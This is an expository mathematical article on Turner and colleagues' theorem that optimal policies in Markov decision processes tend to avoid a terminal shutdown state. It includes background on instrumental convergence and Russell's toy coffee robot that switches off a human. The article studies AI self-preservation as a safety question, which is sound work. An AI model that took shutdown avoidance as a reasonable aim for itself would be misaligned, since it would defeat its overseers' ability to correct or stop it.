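# Farsighted optimal policies, recurrent cycles and shutdown avoidance in Markov decision processes

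## Decision processes, discounting and the shutdown state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At each step, the world is in one of a list of states, and an agent picks an action that sets the probabilities of the next state. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s and are now the usual way to describe problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from numerical rewards.

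AI safety researchers have used this language to ask whether an agent that acts optimally for its rewards would let somebody shut it down. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, answered this for a broad class of simple worlds by counting reward functions. Loosely, if one choice leads to a set of states and cycles in which the agent could remain forever, and another leads to a smaller set that matches part of the first, then the first choice is better in the long run for most reward functions. A shutdown state with no way out is only one state in which the agent can remain, so if the world has several other such states or cycles, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

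Here, "most" means that when any list of rewards is assigned to the states in every possible order, at least as many assignments strictly favour the first side as strictly favour the second.

Turner and colleagues study policies that are already optimal, so their model includes no learning, and they caution that trained policies are rarely optimal. The agent sees the exact state of the world at every step, whereas in most real tasks an agent sees only part of it. The agent is also the only one in the model who makes choices. If a person might press the off switch, the modeller has to include that person's behaviour in the transition probabilities, as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to richer settings, but they have not proved it, and they say they do not yet understand formally when an agent's pursuit of power takes power away from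 others.

### Where the question came from

Omohundro (2008) raised this worry before the theorem existed, arguing in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including one to protect themselves from harm. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

The best-known form of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one such aim. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, the agent can often further that goal by still being around then, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom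 thought Omohundro's word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a felt urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns, for example, but nobody says they have a drive to do so.

Both arguments rely on phrases like "a wide range" and "almost all", but neither gives a way of counting. That gap mattered in 2019, when Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a *Scientific American* opinion piece that intelligence does not by itself generate a drive to dominate. The public online argument that followed is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

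Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied to LeCun and Zador with a toy MDP in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A "human" has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy presses the button, and Russell pointed out that nobody had put in any emotion or survival instinct. LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to survive once the coffee arrives, and that competent designers would put safeguards into the objective. Zador doubted that attacking people would be optimal outside the toy model, since people might retaliate. He guessed that the scenarios in which it is optimal come "close to a set of measure 0", meaning a negligible share.

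Russell was right about his own MDP, but one example shows only that such a case exists. Zador's remark was about how common such cases are, and he had not counted them either. Turner made much the same complaint in a later review of the debate, arguing that the disputants should have fixed an environment, stated their beliefs about the agent's objective, and then argued about the probability that seeking power is optimal. LeCun's separate point about safeguards concerns the objectives that designers would actually choose, which a count of possible objectives cannot settle.

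Turner set out to replace intuition with a theorem. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he used the result to argue against the suggestion that people could just turn off an AI that misbehaves. He wrote that the vast majority of objectives give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown, and that a system smarter than any human would prepare for attempts to turn it off. Only the first claim draws on the mathematics, since the second is an assumption about capability, as he acknowledged. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis for an agent with random desires, and found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping the agent's present desires.

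### States, actions, rewards and policies

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions, both finite. The transition function T takes a state s and an action a and returns a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Turner and colleagues start with ⟨S, A, T⟩, which they call a rewardless MDP. Leaving out the rewards lets them study how the best behaviour changes as the rewards vary while S, A and T stay fixed.

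A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. In this setting, the reward does not depend on the agent's action.

Turner and colleagues consider only deterministic, stationary policies. Such a policy π assigns one fixed action to each state, so there are |A|^|S| policies in all. The restriction is harmless for their purpose because in a finite MDP every reward function has at least one optimal policy of this kind.

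### An eight-state world

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a small world. From the start state, one arrow leads to a shutdown state, one to a room on the left and one to a room on the right. Each room has three states: an entry, an upper state and a lower state. An action always takes the agent where its arrow points.

| State | Where the agent can go next | Can it stay put? |
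|---|---|---|
| Start | Left entry, right entry, shutdown | No |
| Shutdown | Shutdown | Yes, and it has to |
| Left entry | Lower left, upper left | No |
| Lower left | Lower left, upper left | Yes |
| Upper left | Lower left | No |
| Right entry | Lower right, upper right | No |
| Lower right | Lower right, upper right | Yes |
| Upper right | Upper right, lower right | Yes |

No arrow leads back to the start or to either entry, and none connects the two rooms, so the first move permanently commits the agent to one room. Apart from their position, the only difference between the rooms is that the upper right state has an arrow to itself, which the upper left state lacks.

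Three actions are enough for this world if several actions share an arrow wherever a state has fewer than three exits. That gives 3⁸ = 6,561 policies, but they produce only eleven different routes from the start. One goes into shutdown. Four go through the left room, where the agent can enter at the upper or lower state and then either settle in the lower state or alternate between the two. Six go to the right, where an extra loop adds two more possibilities. The theorem counts recurrent state distributions, which are the long-run patterns that routes settle into, rather than the routes themselves.

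### 1-cycles and terminal states

A state is a 1-cycle if at least one action leads from it back to itself with certainty. It is a terminal, or absorbing, state if every action does. Every terminal state is therefore a 1-cycle. The eight-state world has four 1-cycles (shutdown, lower left, lower right and upper right), of which only shutdown is terminal. The upper left state is neither, and an agent can return to it at most every second step.

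The argument about shutdown depends mainly on this difference. Turner and colleagues prove that policies with the highest long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given 1-cycle when others are available. In their example, a robot could idle forever in the centre of a room. The result implies that the robot will tend not to settle there, though it may still roll across the spot or pause there for an hour. Entering a terminal state, however, means settling in it. The result therefore implies that these policies tend to avoid a terminal state altogether, an inference that depends entirely on the state having no exit.

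Modelling shutdown this way follows ordinary practice. Reinforcement learning courses, such as one by Machado at the University of Alberta, add an absorbing state to mark the end of an episode, so that the same notation covers tasks that end and tasks that continue. Textbooks normally give the absorbing state a reward of zero, but Turner and colleagues let it have any reward, as any other state can, and the agent collects that reward at every step after shutdown.

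### Discounted value

To compare routes that never end, one needs a way to add up endless streams of reward. The standard device is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. A policy that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the value

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and if the moves are random, V is the expected value of this sum. A reward of c at every step from now on adds up to c/(1 − γ). A policy is optimal for a given R and γ if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

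Suppose that in the eight-state world the lower right state has reward 1, shutdown has reward 0.6 and every other state has reward 0. From the start, the agent can go straight to shutdown and receive 0.6 at every step after the first, for a value of 0.6γ/(1 − γ). It can also go through the right entry, where the reward is 0, and then stay in the lower right state, for a value of γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 these values are 0.6 and 0.5, so shutdown is optimal. At γ = 0.9 they are 5.4 and 8.1, so going to the lower right state is optimal. The two values are equal at γ = 0.6, and above that the higher reward outweighs the extra step of delay.

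Swapping the two rewards, so that shutdown has reward 1 and the lower right state has 0.6, makes the optimal policy go to shutdown whatever the discount factor. Some reward functions therefore favour shutdown, which is why the result that they favour survival holds only for "most" of them. LeCun's remark about the coffee corresponds exactly to the case where every state still within reach has reward 0. All policies are equally good from then on, including those that enter shutdown.

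As γ approaches 1, the values grow without limit. At γ = 0.99, the two routes in the first example have values of 59.4 and 98.01. Multiplying by 1 − γ rescales these to 0.594 and 0.9801. As γ gets closer to 1, the rescaled values approach 0.6 and 1, the rewards of the two states where the agent ends up staying.

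## Recurrent state distributions as the options of a farsighted agent

The same rescaling gives a limit for every policy. We can see why by separating the states the agent visits under a policy from the rewards in those states.

### Visit distributions

Let e_s be the vector that has one entry for each state, with 1 in the entry for s and 0 everywhere else. If a policy takes the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, then its visit distribution is

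f(γ) = e_{s₀} + γe_{s₁} + γ²e_{s₂} + …

If the moves are random, each term is an average over the states the agent might be in at that step. Each component of f is therefore a discounted count of visits to one state. If the agent in the eight-state world goes through the right entry to the lower right state and stays there, its visit distribution is 1 at the start, γ at the right entry, γ²/(1 − γ) at the lower right state, and 0 at the other five states.

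A policy's value is the inner product of f and the reward vector r, which is the sum of each state's count times its reward. Because f depends on the world and the policy but not on the rewards, Turner and colleagues can compare the same list of visit distributions under every r.

The agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the entries of f always add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying f by 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so each entry becomes the share of discounted time the agent spends in that state. At γ = 0.99, the agent on the route above spends 1% of that time at the start, 0.99% in the right entry and 98.01% in the lower right state.

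### The limit as γ approaches 1

The recurrent state distribution (RSD) of a policy from a given start is the limit of these shares:

d = lim (1 − γ)f(γ) as γ → 1

The simplest case is a self-loop. An agent that starts in a and stays there has f(γ) = e_a/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)f(γ) is e_a for every discount factor, and the RSD is e_a.

Now suppose the agent starts in a and alternates between a and b. It is in a at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in b at the steps between. Summing the two series gives

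f(γ) = (e_a + γe_b)/(1 − γ²)

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), multiplying (e_a + γe_b)/(1 − γ²) by 1 − γ gives (e_a + γe_b)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.5 the shares are two thirds for a and one third for b, because a is visited first. At γ = 0.99 they are about 0.5025 and 0.4975, and as γ approaches 1 each approaches one half. Starting in b gives the same limit.

In a finite deterministic world, the agent must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and since its policy is fixed, it then repeats the same cycle forever. If the cycle has k states, the RSD assigns 1/k to each. There are finitely many steps before the cycle, and each contributes at most 1 − γ to the rescaled total, so their combined share goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

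The limit also exists when moves are random. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy and I the identity matrix. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) includes the formula (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹, whose rows are the rescaled visit distributions from each starting state. Turner and colleagues show that each entry of f is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The rescaled entries are therefore also ratios of polynomials, and they stay between 0 and 1. A ratio of polynomials that stays bounded near γ = 1 has a limit as γ approaches 1, so the rescaled entries do too.

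An RSD is the long-run average, over steps, of the probability of finding the agent in each state. This average has a limit for every finite Markov chain, as *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, and the limit agrees with the discounted one. A theorem in *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) equates an RSD with the state probabilities at a very late step, but this works only if those probabilities converge. For the alternating agent they don't, since the probability of being in a is 1 at every even step and 0 at every odd one, but their running average converges to one half.

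### Average reward and average-optimal policies

The long-run average reward of a policy is the inner product of its RSD with r. A state with a share of 0 contributes nothing to this average, however large its reward. Suppose the right entry has a reward of 100. An agent on its way to the lower right state collects this reward once, which adds 100γ(1 − γ) to the rescaled value. This term is 0.99 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, and it approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

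A policy is average-optimal if, from every state, its RSD has the highest average reward among all the RSDs available from that state. The policy therefore has to choose well even in states it would never enter from the start. With the earlier rewards of 1 for the lower right state, 0.6 for shutdown and 0 elsewhere, an average-optimal policy goes right from the start, moves down from the upper right state, and stays in the lower right state. From the right entry it may go up or down first, since a one-step delay does not change the average. An agent with any discount factor γ between 0 and 1 would go straight down, so average-optimality is a looser standard than optimality for discount factors close to 1.

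### The six RSDs of the eight-state world

The eleven routes from the start lead to only six RSDs:

| Long-run pattern | Routes leading to it | Average reward | Can it be the only best choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in shutdown | 1 | Reward of shutdown | Yes |
| Always in lower left | 2 | Reward of lower left | Yes |
| Half in lower left, half in upper left | 2 | Mean of those two rewards | Yes |
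| Always in lower right | 2 | Reward of lower right | Yes |
| Always in upper right | 2 | Reward of upper right | Yes |
| Half in lower right, half in upper right | 2 | Mean of those two rewards | No |

A farsighted agent starts with these six patterns as its options. Its first move narrows them to one if it goes to shutdown, two if it goes left and three if it goes right.

The last row of the table is different because its average reward is the mean of two states' rewards, which can't exceed the larger of the two. If the lower right and upper right states have different rewards, the agent does better by staying in the better one. If the rewards are equal, alternating only ties with staying. Turner and colleagues call such an RSD dominated. An RSD is non-dominated if at least one reward function makes its average reward strictly higher than that of every other RSD available from the same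 start.

In the left room the agent cannot stay in the upper state, so alternating is the only way to keep coming back to it. If the upper left state has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, alternating has an average reward of 0.5 and the other five patterns have 0. If the lower right state has 0.4 instead of 0, alternating on the left is still the best choice, but at 0.6 the agent should go right. Alternating on the left is strictly better than every other pattern under some reward functions, so it is non-dominated. Five of the six RSDs are therefore non-dominated.

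A dominated RSD can be optimal, but only when it ties with another RSD. Turner and colleagues prove that for every reward function, at least one non-dominated RSD reaches the highest average. They do this by changing the rewards very slightly, so that one of the tied RSDs beats all the others. Dropping the dominated RSDs therefore never lowers the best average the agent can get.

They also prove that if the agent can be certain of reaching a 1-cycle and staying there, the RSD for doing so is always non-dominated. The proof uses a reward function that assigns 1 to that state and 0 to every other state. Staying there gives an average reward of 1, while any other RSD puts some weight on other states, so its average is lower. Shutdown therefore counts as a real option whenever the agent can reach it with certainty.

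Turner and colleagues contrast their definition of "non-dominated" with the looser one in Regan and Boutilier (2010), which counts a policy's visit distribution as non-dominated if it is optimal for some reward function in a chosen set, even in a tie. If that set includes the reward function that is 0 everywhere, nothing is dominated, because every policy is optimal for that function.

### Why only corners can be unique optima

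Non-domination also has a geometric meaning. Each RSD is a point in a space with one axis per state. A reward vector sets a direction in this space, and the average reward measures how far along that direction a point lies. The RSDs and all the points the agent could reach by choosing a policy at random before it starts form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and a finite number of corners.

If a point lies on the line segment between two others, its average reward lies between theirs, so it cannot exceed both. A point inside the polytope, or partway along an edge or face, is therefore never the unique best. But each corner is the single furthest point in some direction, so the non-dominated RSDs are exactly the corners.

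In the right room, the points for staying in the lower state and staying in the upper state are the two ends of an edge, and alternating between them is the midpoint. In the left room, alternating is also halfway between "always lower" and "always upper", but no policy achieves "always upper", so the edge stops at the halfway point and alternating is a corner.

This picture is standard in MDP theory, though usually with one axis for each state-action pair. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that, in that version, the discounted value is linear in the visit frequencies and the corners come from deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that some deterministic policy produces each corner. Each corner is the unique best point for some reward function, and that reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, which must therefore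 produce the corner. *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2017) has the matching result for average reward.

The choice of axes affects which patterns are corners. With an axis for each state-action pair, alternating in the right room is a corner, since it uses two moves that an agent staying put never makes. Rewarding the moves up and down would make alternating the single best choice. Turner and colleagues attach rewards only to states, so two patterns that spend the same time in each state are the same option, and alternating lies at the middle of the edge. The count of five non-dominated RSDs depends on attaching rewards only to states.

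### Recurrent classes and random transitions

With random transitions, a policy no longer has to end in a single cycle. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. Turner and colleagues cite Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* for the general theory. A state is recurrent if the agent is certain to return after leaving it, and transient if there is some chance that it never does. The recurrent states form separate classes. Within a class, the agent can get from any state to any other, but it can never leave the class. In a deterministic world, each recurrent class is a cycle.

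Whether a state is recurrent can depend on the policy. In the eight-state world, the start and the two entries are transient under every policy, and shutdown is always a recurrent class of its own. The upper left state is recurrent if the agent alternates in that room, and transient if the agent stays in the lower left state once it gets there.

Once the agent is inside a class, the long-run share of time it spends in each state follows the stationary distribution, the only distribution over the class that another step leaves unchanged. Suppose a class has two states, a and b, and at each step the agent moves from a to b with probability 0.1 and from b to a with probability 0.3. The shares stay the same only if the flows in the two directions are equal, so a's share times 0.1 must equal b's share times 0.3. That gives 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b. The average reward is the sum of each state's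 share times its reward, which LibreTexts' *Markov Chains with Rewards* calls the gain.

If the agent starts in a transient state, it may end up in any of several classes. Its long-run share in a state is then the probability of ending up in that state's class, multiplied by the state's share within the class (*Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, lecture slides). Suppose a move leads to shutdown with probability 0.2 and otherwise into the class just described. The RSD is then 0.2 on shutdown, 0.6 on a and 0.2 on b. This RSD averages over two outcomes, since in any single run the agent is either shut down for good or never shut down.

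If an action leads to one terminal state with probability p and to another with probability 1 − p, the resulting RSD assigns them those same probabilities. When the agent can also reach each state for certain, this gamble lies on the line between two other options, so it is dominated. When the agent can reach the second state for certain but the first only through the gamble, the gamble is non-dominated. Mixtures like these also make it harder to match one set of RSDs exactly with another.

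*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) defines an MDP as unichain if every deterministic policy produces only one recurrent class. Many results about average reward assume this, because the long-run share of time spent in each state then does not depend on where the agent starts. An agent can avoid shutdown forever only in an MDP that is not unichain. Shutdown is a terminal state, which forms a recurrent class under every policy, so in a unichain MDP it is the only recurrent class and every policy eventually reaches it.

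### States, cycles and non-dominated RSDs

It is easy to confuse the number of states an agent can reach with the number of cycles it can follow, or with the number of non-dominated RSDs. The three can be very different, even in deterministic worlds:

| World | States | Cycles | RSDs | Non-dominated RSDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right room | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| One-way ring of ten states | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
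| Ten states, each with an arrow to every state including itself | 10 | 1,112,083 | 1,023 | 10 |
| The same ten states without the arrows to themselves | 10 | 1,112,073 | 1,013 | 45 |

The ring has ten states but only one long-run pattern, so a farsighted agent can have no choice even in a large world. The fourth world has over a million cycles, but cycles that visit the same states in a different order have the same RSD, so there is one RSD for each non-empty set of states. Only the ten RSDs of single-state cycles are non-dominated, because the RSD of any longer cycle is an average of these.

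In the last world the agent can no longer stay put, so the non-dominated RSDs are the 45 ways of alternating between two states. That is up from 10, even though the agent has fewer moves than before and can never get a higher average reward.

The two rooms show the opposite problem, because each has two non-dominated RSDs but the right room is better. If one of the two states where the agent can spend its time has reward 1 and the other has 0, the agent can always average 1 in the right room. In the left room, it can average 1 if the reward of 1 is in the lower state, but only 0.5 if that reward is in the upper state. Comparing two sets of RSDs therefore requires matching their members state by state as well as counting them.

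## The theorem that larger sets of cycles win for most reward functions

Turner and colleagues match sets of long-run patterns by relabelling states. Their proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller of two matched sets with one that favours the larger set, and no two of these reward functions share a partner.

### Involutions and copies

A permutation of the states gives each state a new label, with no label used twice. An involution is a permutation that undoes itself when we apply it again, so it swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest unchanged.

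A permutation φ acts on an RSD by moving each state's share to the state's new label. In the eight-state world, let φ swap lower left with lower right, and upper left with upper right. This turns "always in lower left" into "always in lower right", and alternating in the left room into alternating in the right room. If D′ is a set of RSDs, φ·D′ is the set we get by applying φ to each member. A set D contains a copy of D′ if φ·D′ is a subset of D for some involution φ.

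Let D′ be the two RSDs of the left room and D the three RSDs of the right room. D contains a copy of D′ and one more RSD, "always in upper right". The left room does not contain a copy of the right room, because it has too few RSDs. This is still true if we ignore the dominated RSD on the right, because a permutation turns staying in one state into staying in another, and the agent can stay in two states in the right room but only one in the left.

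Alternating on the right is dominated, but if we dropped it from D, the match would fail because alternating on the left would have no copy in the right room. The theorem therefore allows dominated RSDs in both sets.

Requiring an involution rather than any permutation often adds no restriction. If the RSDs in D′ use none of the states that their copies use, we can turn any permutation that produces the copies into an involution by swapping each state used by D′ with its new label and leaving all other states fixed.

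### Orbits and "most"

Permutations act on rewards in the same way, by moving each state's reward to the state's new label. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can make from it by permuting the states. If the eight states have eight different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. If one state has reward 1 and the others have 0, the orbit has eight members, one for each place the 1 can go. If every state has the same reward, the orbit has only one member.

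The theorem also covers uncertainty about the rewards. Let μ be a probability distribution over reward functions. We sample from φ·μ by drawing a reward function from μ and permuting its rewards with φ. The orbit of μ is the set of distributions φ·μ for all permutations φ. A known reward function is the special case in which μ puts all its probability on that function.

The quantity p_μ(D) is the probability that D contains a best RSD, meaning one with the highest average reward available from the start. Turner and colleagues call this the average optimality probability. For a single reward function, it is either 1 or 0. It can be 1 for both D and D′ if each contains a best RSD, or 0 for both if every best RSD lies elsewhere. A member μ of an orbit strictly favours D over D′ if p_μ(D) > p_μ(D′).

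Most reward functions favour D over D′ if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour D as strictly favour D′. Members that give D and D′ equal probabilities count for neither. Turner and colleagues compare this to giving each member of the orbit one vote, though they note that some members may be more likely than others to be specified in practice.

If μ draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves μ unchanged, so its orbit contains only μ. A result about most members of the orbit then becomes the inequality p_μ(D) ≥ p_μ(D′).

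### What the theorem states

The support of an RSD is the set of states to which it gives a positive share. Theorem 6.13 in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* concerns two sets D and D′ of RSDs that are available from the same start state, and it has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′ through an involution φ.
- No RSD in D or D′ shares a state of its support with any non-dominated RSD that lies outside both sets.

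If both hold, most reward functions, and most distributions over them, favour D over D′ in the orbit sense. If D also includes a non-dominated RSD that is not in φ·D′, the reverse does not hold, so in at least one orbit, strictly more members favour D than favour D′.

The disjointness condition requires only that the RSDs in D and D′ share no states with the non-dominated RSDs outside both sets. RSDs within D may overlap, as "always in lower right" and alternating on the right do, and an RSD in D may overlap with one in D′. When comparing the two rooms, the only non-dominated RSD outside both sets is shutdown, which shares no state with either room. Both conditions therefore hold, and "always in upper right" is the extra non-dominated RSD.

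### The proof

The proof uses the fact that relabelling the states and their rewards together does not change any average reward. If an agent spends half its time in a state with reward 0.8, that state contributes 0.4 to its average reward, and it still contributes 0.4 when the time share and the reward both move to another label.

The involution φ may also swap states outside the supports of D′ and its copy φ·D′. To remove these swaps, let X be the union of the two supports, and let φ′ agree with φ on X and fix every other state. Since φ exchanges the two supports, it maps X onto itself, so φ′ is also an involution, and φ′·D′ = φ·D′.

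Turner and colleagues define X more broadly, as all states in the support of D or D′, which leaves a small gap. Suppose D′ contains only shutdown, D contains the right room's RSDs, and φ swaps shutdown with lower right, and upper right with the start. Their X contains upper right but not the start. The trimmed map would then send both upper right and the start to the start, so it would not be a permutation. The narrower X avoids this problem.

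We can form a smaller list of options from D′, its copy φ·D′ and the non-dominated RSDs outside D and D′. Applying φ′ leaves this list unchanged. It swaps D′ with the copy, and it does not affect the outside RSDs because, by the disjointness condition, they give no share to any state in X.

Suppose that, under a reward function R, D′ contains a best RSD among all those available. Then D′ also contains a best RSD on the smaller list, since we have only removed competing RSDs.

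Applying φ′ to both R and the smaller list leaves the list unchanged but moves its best member from D′ into the copy. So under the swapped rewards φ′·R, the copy contains a best RSD on the smaller list.

Finally, we put back all the RSDs that we removed. Some belong to D, so if one of them beats the copy, D still contains a best RSD. The others are dominated RSDs outside both sets, and they can't beat all the non-dominated ones, which are now all on the list. D therefore contains a best RSD under φ′·R.

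This shows that whenever D′ contains a best RSD for R, D contains a best RSD for φ′·R. For a distribution μ, it follows that

p_μ(D′) ≤ p_φ′·μ(D)

which is the inequality in Turner and colleagues' Lemma E.27.

**Pairing the members of an orbit.** Suppose μ strictly favours D′, so that p_μ(D) < p_μ(D′). We can apply the inequality to μ and also to φ′·μ. Since φ′ undoes itself, the second application gives p_φ′·μ(D′) ≤ p_μ(D). Putting these together gives

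p_φ′·μ(D′) ≤ p_μ(D) < p_μ(D′) ≤ p_φ′·μ(D)

so φ′·μ strictly favours D. This is the argument of Lemma E.28. Two different members of the orbit can't have the same partner, because applying φ′ again takes each partner back to the member it came from. Every member that favours D′ therefore has its own partner that favours D, and so at least as many favour D. This proves the main part of the theorem.

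For example, suppose upper left has reward 1, lower right 0.4, lower left 0.2 and every other state 0. Alternating on the left has an average reward of 0.6, the best available. After the swap, upper right has reward 1, lower left 0.4 and lower right 0.2. If we exclude "always in upper right", the best option is alternating on the right, again with an average of 0.6. Restoring "always in upper right" raises the right room's best average to 1.

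Some reward functions that favour the right room have no partner that favours the left. If upper right has reward 1, lower left has 0.6 and every other state has 0, the agent should go right for an average of 1. After the swap, upper left has reward 1 and lower right has 0.6. The agent should still go right, for an average of 0.6, because alternating on the left gives only 0.5. These unmatched cases can give the right room a strict majority.

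### Why the disjointness condition matters

Suppose we compare shutdown with staying in the lower left state, and ignore that an agent in the left room could also alternate. Then D′ contains only "always in shutdown" and D contains only "always in lower left". Swapping the two states turns one into the other, so D contains a copy of D′. However, alternating on the left is a non-dominated RSD outside both sets, and it shares the lower left state with D, so the disjointness condition fails.

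The proof then fails when we apply the swap to the rewards and the smaller list. The swap changes the list because it turns "half in lower left, half in upper left" into "half in shutdown, half in upper left", which no policy can produce.

If the rewards are 1 for upper left, 0.8 for shutdown and 0 elsewhere, shutdown is best, since alternating between upper left and lower left averages only 0.5. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and lower left, staying in lower left gives 0.8 but alternating now averages 0.9, so the new reward function favours alternating when it should have favoured staying in lower left.

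This one failure is enough to reverse the count. A reward function with one 1, one 0.8 and six 0s has 8 × 7 = 56 members in its orbit. Eleven of them strictly favour shutdown, and ten strictly favour staying in the lower left state. In the other 35, the two options tie or neither is best. When rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability 113/480, or about 0.235, and staying in the lower left state is best with probability 0.2.

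Adding the alternating RSD to D solves the problem. D then covers the whole left room and shares no state with any RSD outside the comparison, so the theorem applies, and most reward functions favour the left room over shutdown. The sets must therefore include any competing non-dominated RSD that overlaps with them.

### When the majority is strict

The theorem's claim about strict majorities needs a separate argument, because the pairing alone allows equal numbers on both sides. Turner and colleagues draw all the rewards independently from one continuous distribution. The resulting distribution over reward functions has only one member in its orbit, so it is enough to show that D is strictly more likely to be optimal under that member. Their idea is that an extra non-dominated RSD in D is uniquely best for a range of rewards with positive probability, which should give D the higher probability.

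This works for the two rooms, and we can also see it by counting. If we give reward 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the other six, the orbit has 28 members. Eleven strictly favour the right room over the left, eight strictly favour the left, and nine favour neither.

With random transitions, however, the stated condition is not always enough. Suppose that from the start the agent can choose among three actions leading to two terminal states, a and b:

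| Action | Chance of ending in a | Chance of ending in b |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second gamble | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Certain route | 0 | 1 |

Let D′ contain the first gamble, and let D contain the second gamble and the certain route. Swapping a and b turns the first gamble into the second, so D contains a copy of D′. No RSD lies outside the two sets, so the disjointness condition holds. The certain route is non-dominated and not in the copy, so the condition for a strict majority also holds.

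But D′ contains a best RSD exactly when a's reward is at least as high as b's, and D contains one exactly when b's is at least as high as a's. Swapping a and b turns every reward function that favours one set into one that favours the other, so each orbit contains equal numbers of both, and neither set has a strict majority.

The mistake is in Lemma E.26, which infers a strict inequality from the fact that the extra RSD is sometimes uniquely best. In this example, the certain route is best only when the second gamble already beats the first. It improves the agent's average but never changes which side wins. The mistake does not affect the main part of the theorem or the strict majorities in the eight-state world, which we can check by counting.

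### No single 1-cycle is favoured

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state. Suppose the agent can be certain of reaching either of two 1-cycles, x and y, and staying there. Let D′ contain only "always in x", and let D contain every other RSD available from the start. Swapping x and y turns "always in x" into "always in y", which belongs to D. No RSD lies outside D and D′, so the disjointness condition holds automatically. Most reward functions therefore favour ending up somewhere other than x.

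If shutdown is x, one other reachable 1-cycle is enough for the corollary to apply. The rest of the world can have any structure, including random transitions, as long as the agent can reach both states with certainty.

The result is weakest when there are only two 1-cycles and no other RSDs. In that case, if the two states' rewards differ, exactly half of each orbit favours x and half favours y. If a third 1-cycle is reachable, the corollary implies that the reverse statement fails, so in some orbit a strict majority favours ending up somewhere other than x.

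We can say much more if all the states have different rewards. Suppose the agent can reach n 1-cycles with certainty, including x. Staying in x can be best only if x has the highest reward of the n. Starting from any such reward function, we can swap x's reward with that of each of the other n − 1 states. This gives n − 1 new reward functions in which another 1-cycle has the highest reward, so staying in x is not best.

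No two of these starting functions lead to the same new function, because we can recover the starting function by swapping the reward of the 1-cycle that is now highest back with x's. So each permutation of the rewards in which x is best has its own n − 1 permutations in which x is not best, and x is best in at most 1/n of the orbit. With ten reachable 1-cycles, for example, shutdown is best for at most a tenth of the permutations.

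The bound is exact when staying in one of the n states is best for every permutation. This happens in the ten-state world where every state has an arrow to every state, including itself, so staying in any given state is best for exactly one tenth of the permutations. If longer cycles can sometimes beat all the 1-cycles, the share for x can fall below 1/n.

Turner and colleagues ask whether a theorem that holds through a million involutions guarantees a stronger tendency than one that holds through a single involution. For 1-cycles with different rewards, it does, because each additional swap provides a separate partner. In general, though, two involutions could lead to the same partner, so counting involutions is not enough to establish a stronger tendency. In his later dissertation, Turner gives lower bounds on how widespread these tendencies are. He reports that as the power at stake increases,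 a greater proportion of settings of a decision-making procedure lead to power-seeking.

### How often shutdown wins in the eight-state world

The eight-state world has four reachable 1-cycles, so if all the rewards differ, shutdown is best for at most a quarter of the permutations. The exact share depends on the rewards. The table compares shutdown with all the other RSDs together, for four different orbits:

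| Rewards to be permuted | Members of the orbit | Only shutdown is best | Shutdown is not best | Shutdown ties for best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 and seven 0s | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Two 1s and six 0s | 28 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Seven 1s and one 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| The numbers 1 to 8 | 40,320 | 9,420 | 30,492 | 408 |

In the orbit with a single 1, shutdown is not optimal for four members. These put the 1 on a state in one of the rooms where the agent can keep returning (lower left, upper left, lower right or upper right). One member puts the 1 on shutdown. The other three put it on the start or one of the two entries, which the agent can't keep returning to, so every RSD has an average reward of 0 and shutdown ties with the rest.

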